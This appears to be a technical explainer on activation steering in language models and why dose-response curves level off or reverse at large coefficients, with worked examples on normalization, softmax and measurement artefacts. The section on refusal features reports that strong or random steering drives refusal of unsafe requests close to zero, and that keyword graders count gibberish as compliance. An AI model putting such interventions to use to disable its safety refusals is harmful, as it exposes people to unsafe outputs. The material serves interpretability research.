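# Why steering effects in language models level off or reverse at large feature coefficients

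## Steering a feature and plotting its effect against dose

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its prompt or trained weights. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and observes how the output changes. In a May 2024 demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic strengthened a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

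Steering also tests whether a component affects the model's behaviour. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a component could respond consistently to a topic and still have no function, so they turn it up or down and look for a change in behaviour.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how strongly a model expressed personas and personality traits at different steering coefficients. Trait expression scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined as the coefficient increased towards 20. Coherence and relevance fell throughout this range. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting and style, did better under stronger steering. Seeing where such a curve could bend requires following the added vector through the network.

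### From the residual stream to the next token

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and every layer adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

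Most large language models are built from "pre-norm" blocks, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes in four steps. A block takes the residual stream h, computes a = Attention(Norm(h)), and adds it to get h′ = h + a. It then computes m = MLP(Norm(h′)) and adds that to get h″ = h′ + m, which goes to the next block. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Norm is LayerNorm or, more often now, RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant; LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. With either one, attention and the MLP receive a vector of roughly standard size, however large h has become.

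After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce a number for each token called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as p = softmax(W·Norm(h)), where h is the stream after the final layer.

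Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds halfway up has a direct path to the output, staying in the sum to the end unless a later layer cancels it. The vector also has an indirect path, because it changes the input to every later layer and therefore what each one adds. Elhage and colleagues leave out normalization because, up to a variable scaling factor, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a large added vector changes the scaling factor, which is why normalization flattens the response to large doses.

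### Features and decoder directions

Researchers rarely steer with single neurons, because one neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. They instead use features, which are directions in activation space that tend to stand for one recognizable thing. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ), where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder approximately rebuilds x as a learned offset b plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total amount of activation, so only a few features are active at a time. The vector vᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which researchers add to the model's activations to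 steer with that feature.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The vectors rebuilt from these features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the rest is error that no feature describes.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reconstructs an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so its features approximate the MLP's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to.

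### Adding and clamping

The basic way to steer a model is to add a multiple of a steering vector v to a hidden activation h. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes this as h ← h + αv, where α is the steering coefficient, or dose. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

The alternative is clamping, which Templeton and colleagues used. The researcher fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value, rebuilds the stream from the SAE with that value in place, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that nothing else is lost. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes both addition and clamping. If the feature's current activation is f(h) and the target is t, the rest of the reconstruction cancels, and the clamped stream is h + (t − f(h))v. Clamping is thus addition with a coefficient that varies from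 token to token. With a target of 10, a token where the feature is silent gets the full 10, a token where it is already at 3 gets 7, and a token where it is at 12 has 2 taken away. *AxBench* also includes a variant that only raises the activation, which made no significant difference to steering performance. Still, a plot against an added coefficient and a plot against a clamped value have different horizontal axes, even when both are labeled "steering strength".

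Studies also differ in where in the text they steer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, add the vector at every position, including the prompt. The method in *CorrSteer* (2025) starts at the last prompt token and steers only as the model generates. The same α is a larger intervention in the first set-up, because the model can also attend to steered positions throughout the prompt.

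### How large is a coefficient of 10?

Without more information the question has no answer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the residual stream at the layer they steered in three small instruction-tuned models, and found lengths that differ by a factor of 45. They scaled each decoder direction to length one, so that α is simply the length of the added vector, and they chose a different range of coefficients for each model. Dividing by the length of the stream gives the relative dose:

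| Model | Average stream length | Range of α | Relative dose at the end of the range | Relative dose at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1577 | ±1000 | 0.63 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | ±400 | 0.52 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | ±10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A coefficient of 10 is at the top of the range in Llama but negligible in Qwen. If v is not a unit vector, the numerator should be α times the length of v, which is the length of the added vector.

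The relative dose of a fixed coefficient also varies within one model. The stream's length of 1577 for Qwen is an average over prompt positions. Over the text that the model generates, the stream is only about 840 long, so a coefficient of 1000 is a relative dose of about 1.2, nearly double the figure in the table. Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows rapidly from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 70B, as one would expect when every layer adds to it, so a fixed α is a smaller relative dose at a later layer.

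The other common way to scale the coefficient is relative to the feature's natural activation. The clamping formula in *AxBench* multiplies the steering factor by the feature's largest recorded activation, which depends on the texts searched. *CorrSteer* sets the coefficient to the feature's average activation on examples where the model did its task well. Activation values are not directly comparable between SAEs with different preprocessing. Templeton and colleagues, for example, rescale the model's activations before training their SAEs. There is also no agreed convention for how large a coefficient to use. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven", and when they switched on a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often needed values well above its typical activation.

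A dose can be large by one of these measures and small by the other. Relative dose measures how big the disturbance is for the layers that follow, while a multiple of the natural activation measures how far the feature has gone beyond anything the model normally produces. If a feature never exceeds 2 in a stream of length 100, steering it at five times its maximum is extreme by the second measure, but the relative dose is only 0.1.

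The effect of steering depends on direction as well as size, so a curve for one feature may not apply to another at the same relative dose. In one comparison on Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together and, separately, pushed along random directions. They matched the sizes so that both distorted the residual stream by about the same amount. Suppressing the features filled 7 of 72 completions with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions.

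### What stands on the vertical axis

A dose-response curve plots a measured effect against the steering coefficient. The effect saturates when a larger coefficient no longer increases it, and reverses when it rises and then falls as the coefficient grows. Both definitions depend on what is measured, which varies between studies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list several measures from earlier work, including the probability of a single next token, the probability of a target behaviour, the difference in logits between tokens for and against that behaviour, the presence of a concept in the text, and a score for a trait.

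The shape of the curve depends partly on how the effect is measured. Logits have no upper limit, while probabilities cannot exceed one. The activation of a downstream feature can stay at zero until its input crosses a threshold, so its curve may be flat at low doses too. A judge, usually another language model, scores generated text on a scale with a maximum, and that text comes from hundreds of passes through the network, each building on the words before it.

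The difference between logits and probabilities causes the most confusion. Suppose a model must answer Yes or No, and steering at dose α changes the log-odds (the logit of Yes minus the logit of No) linearly, as b + aα. The probability of Yes is then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + aα))), which is an S-curve. With b = −4 and a = 1, doses of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 give probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Raising the dose from 2 to 4 adds 38 percentage points, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds less than two. The slope of the curve is a·p·(1 − p), so it approaches zero as p approaches one, even though the log-odds keep rising at the same rate.

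In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a psychopath. They steered with the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, not with an SAE feature. The share of persona-matching answers followed an S-curve in the steering magnitude, as a straight line in log-odds would predict. Their full formula, which adds a term for the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. They fitted it to averages, within a range of magnitudes they chose because the response there goes in only one direction. At larger magnitudes the linear effect broke down.

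The probability of an output can level off as the steering coefficient grows without any special mechanism inside the network. Plotting the log-odds as well can test for this. If the log-odds still rise in a straight line where the probability has gone flat, the softmax alone accounts for the saturation.

When there are only two possible answers, a reversal in probability means the log-odds reversed too, because probability always rises with log-odds. With a full vocabulary, one token's logit can climb steadily while its probability drops, because another token's logit climbs faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a simplified model, where logits change linearly with steering strength, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then declines.

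### Why it matters for attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features drive which others on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compute it in an interpretable stand-in for the model, where transcoder features replace the MLPs, and the attention patterns and normalization factors keep their original values. Each edge is therefore linear, so raising feature A raises the input to feature B in proportion. To check an edge, researchers change A in the original model and see whether B responds. If B barely moves, or rises and then falls, the graph may be wrong, or the edge may be right at A's strength on that prompt but the large dose pushed some later step out of the range where effects stay proportional. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest that initially inactive components could switch on and dampen the change. When they tested their graphs by turning features off, the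 effect on later features matched the graph's predictions fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts. Turning a feature off removes only what was already there, however, so the result is weak evidence about what happens at several times a feature's normal strength.

### Where the curve can bend

From the layer where the vector αv enters, the forward pass offers these places for the response to depart from a straight line:

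1. At the point of entry, because decoder directions overlap. If two of them have cosine similarity c (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), adding α of one shifts the other by about αc, by the estimate in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). A large dose therefore brings neighbouring features along with it.
2. At each normalization, which rescales the lengthened stream before attention or an MLP receives it.
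3. In attention, where a softmax converts scores into weights that cannot exceed one.
4. In later layers, whose own outputs may shift in a way that offsets the added vector.
5. At the final normalization and softmax, where all the tokens in the vocabulary compete for a total probability of one.
6. In the generated text, since every token the model picks becomes part of its next input.

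## The shapes that measured curves take

### The Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B

Golden Gate Claude ran inside a closed model for a single day, so outsiders could not vary its steering coefficient. An open imitation uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32. The feature's largest recorded natural activation is 4.77. The experimenters scaled its decoder direction to length one and added it with a range of coefficients. At each coefficient, they generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 50 everyday instructions. A judge model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent.

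At low coefficients the answers resembled the unsteered model's. References to the tower appeared once the coefficient reached about half the typical length of the residual stream, which is around 15 at that layer. Fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly over the same range. At larger coefficients the references disappeared again and the model wrote strings like "E E E E". The experimenters chose the best coefficient by the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. Even at that coefficient, the average grade for mentioning the tower was only about 0.75, with 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

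The effect of a given coefficient differed widely between prompts, which those averages don't show. When the prompt was "Who are you?", the output at coefficient 8 described the model as a large metal structure, and the output at 11 was repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, coefficient 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower.

Anthropic reported steering at 5 to 10 times a feature's largest natural activation. For this feature, that would mean coefficients of about 24 to 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. It is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet remained coherent under so much stronger steering.

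### Fifty behaviours in one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) describes the sweep behind the inverted U in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, another version of the same study. Bas and Novak also steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, but they used differences between average activations on contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. Their 50 behaviours include punctuation habits, pirates, personality traits, deception and Marie Curie. They varied the coefficient from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on trait expression, coherence and relevance.

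Coherence and relevance approached zero at the largest coefficients. Style cues and personas such as the pirate reached the highest peaks in trait expression. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst. This ranking is less certain than the shape of the curve, because in the same paper's comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and only 67.1 on personas.

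Where the peak falls depends partly on how well the researcher built the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to build the vector and tried coefficients from 1 to 10. With few examples, trait expression peaked at a low coefficient, but with more examples it kept growing as the coefficient rose. They suggest that larger datasets remove noise from the vector. If so, a reversal at a low coefficient may reflect a noisy vector more than a limit on the behaviour.

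### The usable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's earlier *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology at nine steering factors between −20 and 20, a range Anthropic calls arbitrary. The main measure was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. A test of medical questions gave similar results.

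This curve measures general ability, so it doesn't show whether the features' own effects level off. Anthropic tested bias and political opinions only at coefficients between −5 and 5, where the model still worked well. Some effects in that range were large. For example, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Small wiggles in the curves mean little, because Anthropic estimated each probability from only ten samples per question.

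### Sparse features in 2026

The most informative recent sweeps record text quality alongside the target effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for three features in Qwen3-1.7B. The features are named here for the kind of text that activates them most. They measured the percentage of answers that contained philosophical vocabulary or a disclaimer such as "as an AI", and the percentage that were degenerate, meaning very short or repeating a single word or character many times in a row.

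| Feature and readout | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art: philosophical words | 0 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| Humans creating art: degenerate | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Metaphysical questions: philosophical words | 2.8 | 18.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 1.4 |
| Metaphysical questions: degenerate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 88.9 |
| AI self-disclaimer: disclaimers | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
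| AI self-disclaimer: degenerate | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The art feature rises to nearly 100% and stays there. The metaphysics feature follows an inverted U, but the row below it shows that the philosophical words disappear at +1000 because the answers have lost almost all their other content too. The disclaimer feature also rises and falls, but with few degenerate answers by this count.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 features that best distinguished Qwen's philosophical answers, at the same five coefficients. They classed 38 as monotonic or flat and 11 as breakdown. The remaining feature's answers were single words separated by commas, although it had seemed to switch to a different kind of coherent text. So breakdown explained every reversal the screen detected, but the screen could easily have missed a narrow peak between two of the five coefficients.

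In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities was amplified while the model answered questions about soup, engines and flat tyres. The feature's vocabulary was absent at coefficients up to 5 but appeared in 50 to 80% of answers at 10, with text as varied as before. The curve has a threshold and no visible reversal, but the sweep stops at a relative dose of 0.29, below the dose at which the Eiffel Tower feature began to work in the same model.

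He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much clearer reversal with refusal features in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They added the feature's direction at every position except the first and measured how often the models refused unsafe requests. On three sets of prompts, the refusal rate followed an inverted U, peaking at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and falling to nearly zero at larger ones. On one of these sets, steering at the chosen coefficient raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 68.5% to 95%.

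These coefficients must be on a different scale from the ones in the table, because 0.5 times a vector of length one would be far too small to disrupt anything in Qwen3-1.7B.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a steering effect that levels off without reversing. They studied models that choose between tools such as a weather service and a calendar, and steered them by adding the difference between the average activations for two tools. At a coefficient of 1, the instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters switched to the target tool in nearly all of 60 trials with five tools. Accuracy did not decline at the higher strengths they tested. This may be partly because they added the vector only once, at the last prompt token, and the model generated the rest of its answer normally, so the disturbance had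 little chance to build up over a long text.

### Plateau, reversal and collapse

People often say that steering "stops working" at high doses, whether the curve levels off or declines. In a plateau, the target effect saturates. A decline can be a reversal, in which the model still writes sensible text but shows less of the target behaviour, or a collapse, in which the text becomes incoherent and any score that depends on readable text falls.

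A combined score can fall even when the target effect does not. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested two steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. The score for the target concept tended to keep improving as the steering factor grew, but beyond a certain range the model became noticeably less fluent and worse at following instructions. The harmonic mean of the concept, fluency and instruction-following scores therefore peaked at a moderate steering factor.

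*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern for directions from a method called HARP, tested at coefficients from 10 to 800. At a coefficient of 50, the answers still scored 1.84 out of 2 for following instructions. At 200 and above, both fluency and instruction-following collapsed, so the combined score stopped improving even when concept relevance rose. A reader who saw only the combined score would wrongly conclude that the concept had weakened.

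A single dose can also strengthen the target behaviour while badly damaging output quality. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool that selects SAE features and their strengths from a description of the desired behaviour. Across 14 behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised the average behaviour score from 2.78 to 3.34 out of 5, but lowered coherence from 4.57 to 2.24 and accuracy on MMLU questions from 64% to 46%.

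The refusal curve from He and colleagues is harder to classify. They attribute the fall to an overly large coefficient disturbing the model's internal representations and reasoning, which would make it a collapse. In one of their control experiments, steering Qwen3-4B with a randomly chosen feature cut refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 2.3%. There is no particular reason to expect a random feature to oppose refusal, so general disruption seems enough to produce the falling half of the curve. A coherence score at each coefficient would show whether the fall is a collapse.

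The disclaimer feature in Qwen comes closest to a reversal in sensible text. At +500, the model replaced many of its disclaimers with a contemplative voice that "ponders" the nature of thought, and introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. The feature therefore still had a strong effect, and part of the apparent reversal comes from counting disclaimers when the direction mainly promotes something else. The text was also more degraded than the table suggests. Only 12 of 96 answers avoided repeating a five-word phrase while keeping a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

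Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner change of voice in Gemma-2-2B when they turned a similar feature down. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, every answer adopted a collective "we", and the text was about as varied as normal. Suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so this is not a reversal in the sense used here. The switch to "we" shows that the feature's label was incomplete. None of these sweeps contains a clear case of a sparse feature whose target effect rises and then falls while the text stays intact.

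### Bends that come from the measurement

The simplest artefact is a ceiling effect. In the same Gemma experiment, 97.2% of answers contained a disclaimer before any steering, and 97.2% still did at coefficients of +100 and +200. The feature may be pushing the model hard towards disclaimers at those coefficients, but the measured rate could rise by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Steering success can have a ceiling well below 100%. Wu and colleagues tested steering between all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, at the last layer and for one token only. Four of the tool names start with "get". Once the model has written "get", it completes the name from its unsteered representation of the prompt, so steering cannot select among those four. At most 165 pairs, or 79%, can therefore succeed. The strongest models reached 161 to 163 pairs, so their scores of 77 to 78% are close to the maximum the experiment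 allows, though they could be mistaken for partial control.

A score can fall because of how a program or judge grades broken text. In work by He and colleagues, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Gibberish contains none of them, so it gets the same score as full compliance with the request. An answer that repeats "I'm sorry" endlessly would count as a refusal. The Eiffel Tower judge had instructions to ignore grammar and logic when it graded references to the tower, but an answer made up only of the letter E contains no reference to grade.

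Keyword counts can also miss a concept that is still present. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger emotion steering made Qwen2.5 models produce Chinese words that matched the target emotion. A count of English emotion words would show this as a decline. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured next-token probabilities directly for concepts in eleven models, which at least removes the judge and the long generated text from the measurement.

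Filters have the opposite effect and can hide a fall. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any steering condition in which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. That is sensible for finding a usable strength, but the curve ends before most of the damage would appear. Bas and Novak treat an answer as missing if the judge refuses to score it or puts too little probability on a number, so at high steering strengths the average may cover only the answers still readable enough to score.

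The usual checks for broken text also miss some failures. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's first checks looked for immediate repetition and very short answers. In some conditions they flagged no answers, even though the model was recycling whole phrases so much that its vocabulary was about a third as varied as normal. Another common check measures how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model. Recycled phrases are very predictable, so this check scores them better than a coherent but unexpected change of voice.

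### Averages over prompts with different thresholds

A curve averaged over many prompts can rise smoothly even when the model's behaviour on each prompt changes in a single step. Wu and colleagues gradually increased the steering strength for four pairs of tools in three models. The internal activations moved smoothly from one tool towards the other, but the model's choice always flipped in a single step, at a strength that depended on the pair and the model. The behaviour scores from Sprejer and colleagues also cluster at the two ends of the scale, as if steering either worked completely or did nothing.

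Adding a second threshold, where the text breaks down, can produce a plateau. Suppose the concept appears on each prompt at some coefficient t and disappears in gibberish at t + 4, and that t is spread evenly between 4 and 12 across prompts. The share of prompts that show the concept is the share that have switched on minus the share that have broken down:

| Coefficient | Switched on | Broken down | Showing the concept |
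|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 14 | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The average is flat from 8 to 12 because prompts break down exactly as fast as new ones switch on, even though each prompt is either fully on or fully off. The two Eiffel Tower prompts show this on a small scale, with one working at 8 and the other at 11. *Look Before You Steer* found that the coefficient needed for a given effect differs from feature to feature, so averaging over features causes the same problem. Plotting each prompt and feature separately avoids it.

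### Vectors that push the wrong way

A steering curve reverses only if it first rises, so a vector that reduces the target behaviour at every dose has not reversed. Measured gender bias increased by 10% as the factor on Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature went from −5 to 5, although one might expect strengthening a feature that activates on discussions of gender bias to make the model less biased. Anthropic points out that its automatic labels describe the topics that activate a feature, which need not indicate the direction of its effect.

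The sign of the effect can also differ between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that vectors with a positive effect on average often do nothing on some inputs and are counterproductive on others. In tests of difference vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions. Bas and Novak cite earlier work in which whole concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect.

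If steering makes a behaviour more likely on some prompts and less likely on others, the average effect can reverse even when no single prompt's effect does. Suppose all prompts start with a 50% chance of the target behaviour. On 60% of them, the chance climbs to 100% by a coefficient of 4 and stays there. On the other 40%, it declines steadily to zero at a coefficient of 10. The overall rate rises from 50% to 72% at a coefficient of 4, then falls to 60% at 10.

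Testing small positive and negative coefficients can separate these cases. If the vector pushes the wrong way on a prompt, a small positive coefficient lowers the target behaviour and a small negative one raises it. If the effect truly reverses, a small positive coefficient raises the behaviour and only a larger one brings it back down. The two cases are indistinguishable in a sweep that starts at a high coefficient.

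## Normalization caps the influence of one direction

Because normalization rescales the stream before attention and the MLP receive it, a larger coefficient can only change the direction of their input.

Suppose the residual stream vector h has length 100 at the steered layer, and a researcher adds αv, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to h. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum has length √(α² + 100²). Normalization divides the sum by this length, up to a constant factor, so the result has components proportional to α/√(α² + 100²) along v and 100/√(α² + 100²) along h.

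| α | Relative dose | Share along v | Share along h | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 200 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 400 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 76° |

The squares of the two shares add up to one. The first 100 units of v raise its share from 0 to 0.71, while the 200 units between α = 200 and α = 400 add less than 0.08. Over the whole range, the stream's original contents shrink to a quarter of their former strength.

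*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of LayerNorm and RMSNorm always lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose shape depends only on the learned constants. Steering can therefore only move the next layer's input along this surface, however large the coefficient.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the full derivative of RMSNorm, which explains why each extra unit of v has less effect. Normalization divides a small change by the size of the stream and removes the part that points along the stream. Both reductions grow with the dose. At a relative dose of 2, the stream is √5 ≈ 2.2 times its original length, and only 1/√5 of any further v is at a right angle to it. Adding more v therefore moves the normalized stream at a fifth of the initial rate. Most of that movement is not along v, so v's share grows at only 9% of its initial rate.

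Real decoder directions are rarely exactly perpendicular to the stream, but this only shifts and rescales the curve. If c is the cosine similarity between v and h, the formula holds with α + 100c in place of α and 100√(1 − c²) in place of 100. When c is negative, small positive values of α shorten the stream, so normalization enlarges everything else in it. Removing a component has the same effect, which partly explains self-repair.

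*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) reports a matching loss of strength in networks that generate video. Some tokens there have one very large entry, which increases the normalization denominator and shrinks all the other entries. Amplifying that entry progressively weakened what attention and the MLP added to the residual stream, and erasing it strengthened their output. Language models use the same normalization formulas, so adding a large multiple of a direction could disturb later layers even if they hardly respond to that direction, because normalization would shrink everything else.

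### How far along this curve do real experiments go?

Most of the sweeps described earlier end well before the share of v levels off. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's range for Llama-3.1-8B ends at a relative dose of 0.29, where the share of v is 0.28, within 4% of what a straight line would give. Their largest coefficient for Qwen3-1.7B is a relative dose of about 1.2 over the generated text, where the share is 0.77, or 64% of the straight-line value.

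With the Eiffel Tower feature, nearly all answers were gibberish at coefficients above 20. At 20, in a stream with a length of about 15, the share of v is 0.80 and has only partly levelled off, while the stream's original contents keep 60% of their strength. Normalization therefore changes the stream too gradually to explain such an abrupt collapse by itself. It could still contribute if some later computation fails once the prompt's own information drops below a threshold.

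### A ceiling for downstream features

A feature B in a later layer, with encoder vector w and bias b, activates when w·LN(h + αv) + b is positive, where LN is either kind of normalization. As α grows, h becomes negligible and the input to B tends to w·LN(v) + b, so the input stays below a fixed bound however large α becomes.

For example, suppose w·LN equals 1 when the stream points along h and 5 when it points along v, and b is −3. The last column shows the result if the normalization factor stayed at its unsteered value.

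| α | Input to B | Input to B with a frozen factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 18.0 |
| no limit | 2.0 | no limit |

B stays at zero until α reaches about 46, then rises and levels off near 2. A ReLU and a normalization step are enough to produce this curve.

Attribution graphs use the frozen normalization factor. If nothing else changes, this overstates the weighted sum (before the bias) by a factor of √(1 + r²), where r is the relative dose. The error stays below 10% up to a relative dose of about 0.46 and reaches 41% at 1. If steering feature A at such doses barely changes feature B, normalization may be the cause, even if the graph is correct.

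Steering with A alone may fail to activate B at any dose. If the 5 in the example were 2, the weighted sum could never exceed √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, which is not enough to overcome a bias of −3. The connection from A to B would still be positive, since raising A raises B's input at first.

### Rescaling can also turn a rise into a fall

The input to B peaked slightly above its final value, because B also drew on the original contents of the stream. A readout that depends more heavily on those contents reverses more visibly. Take one with weight 0.6 on the original direction and 0.8 on the added one. At relative dose r, its value is (0.6 + 0.8r)/√(1 + r²):

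| Relative dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 4 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Steering rotates the stream from h towards v. The readout direction lies between the two, and the readout is highest when the stream points along it, at a relative dose of 4/3. At larger doses, the stream turns away from the readout direction and the readout falls.

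With positive weights p on the original direction and q on the added one, the readout peaks at √(p² + q²) when the relative dose is q/p, then falls towards q. If p is larger than q, it ends below its starting value. For example, swapping the two weights so that p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 gives a readout that starts at 0.8, peaks at 1.0 at a relative dose of 0.75, and falls towards 0.6. If p is instead zero or negative, the readout rises towards q and never reverses.

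This result is derived from the normalization formula rather than measured on a language model. Whether it matters in practice depends on how often a behaviour needs both the steered concept and information already in the stream, as many plausibly do. For example, to recommend the Eiffel Tower as a sound business idea, a model needs information about both the question and the tower. In the first example, the readout never falls more than 20% below its peak, however large the dose, so a curve that drops to zero needs another explanation.

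### What happens as the dose goes to infinity

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that a steered transformer's logits approach a limit as the coefficient α grows. The transformer has pre-norm blocks and a final normalization before the unembedding matrix W. Steering adds αv to the residual stream at some layer, at every token position, and v must be nonzero at each position. With LayerNorm, v must also remain nonzero after subtracting its mean, because adding the same number to every entry has no effect. As α goes to plus or minus infinity, the logits tend to LN(±v)Wᵀ.

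The proof follows the stream from the steered layer to the end:

1. Each block adds an update to the stream, so the final stream is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of the updates from all later blocks.
2. Attention and the MLP receive only normalized input, which stays on a bounded surface. Their outputs therefore stay bounded too, and so does R(α), since it is a sum over a fixed number of blocks.
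3. As α grows, αv outgrows both h and R(α), and the final stream points more and more nearly along v.
4. The final normalization discards length, so its output tends to LN(v), and multiplying by W gives the limiting logits.

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so at a large enough coefficient the model assigns the same next-token probabilities at every steered position, whether the user asked about soup or tax law.

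The argument applies to each position separately. If a researcher steers only the last prompt token, the prediction at that token approaches the same limit, but later tokens have their own residual streams, which are not steered directly. The steered token affects them only through attention, which uses the normalized version of its stream, so its influence on them is bounded. This may be another reason tool-choice accuracy held up at higher strengths in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

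### The plateau in cross-entropy

If the output distribution stops changing, the model's average error should too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this with cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They used a million tokens of web text and eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models. Cross-entropy rose roughly as a parabola on both sides of α = 0, then levelled off at large positive and negative coefficients.

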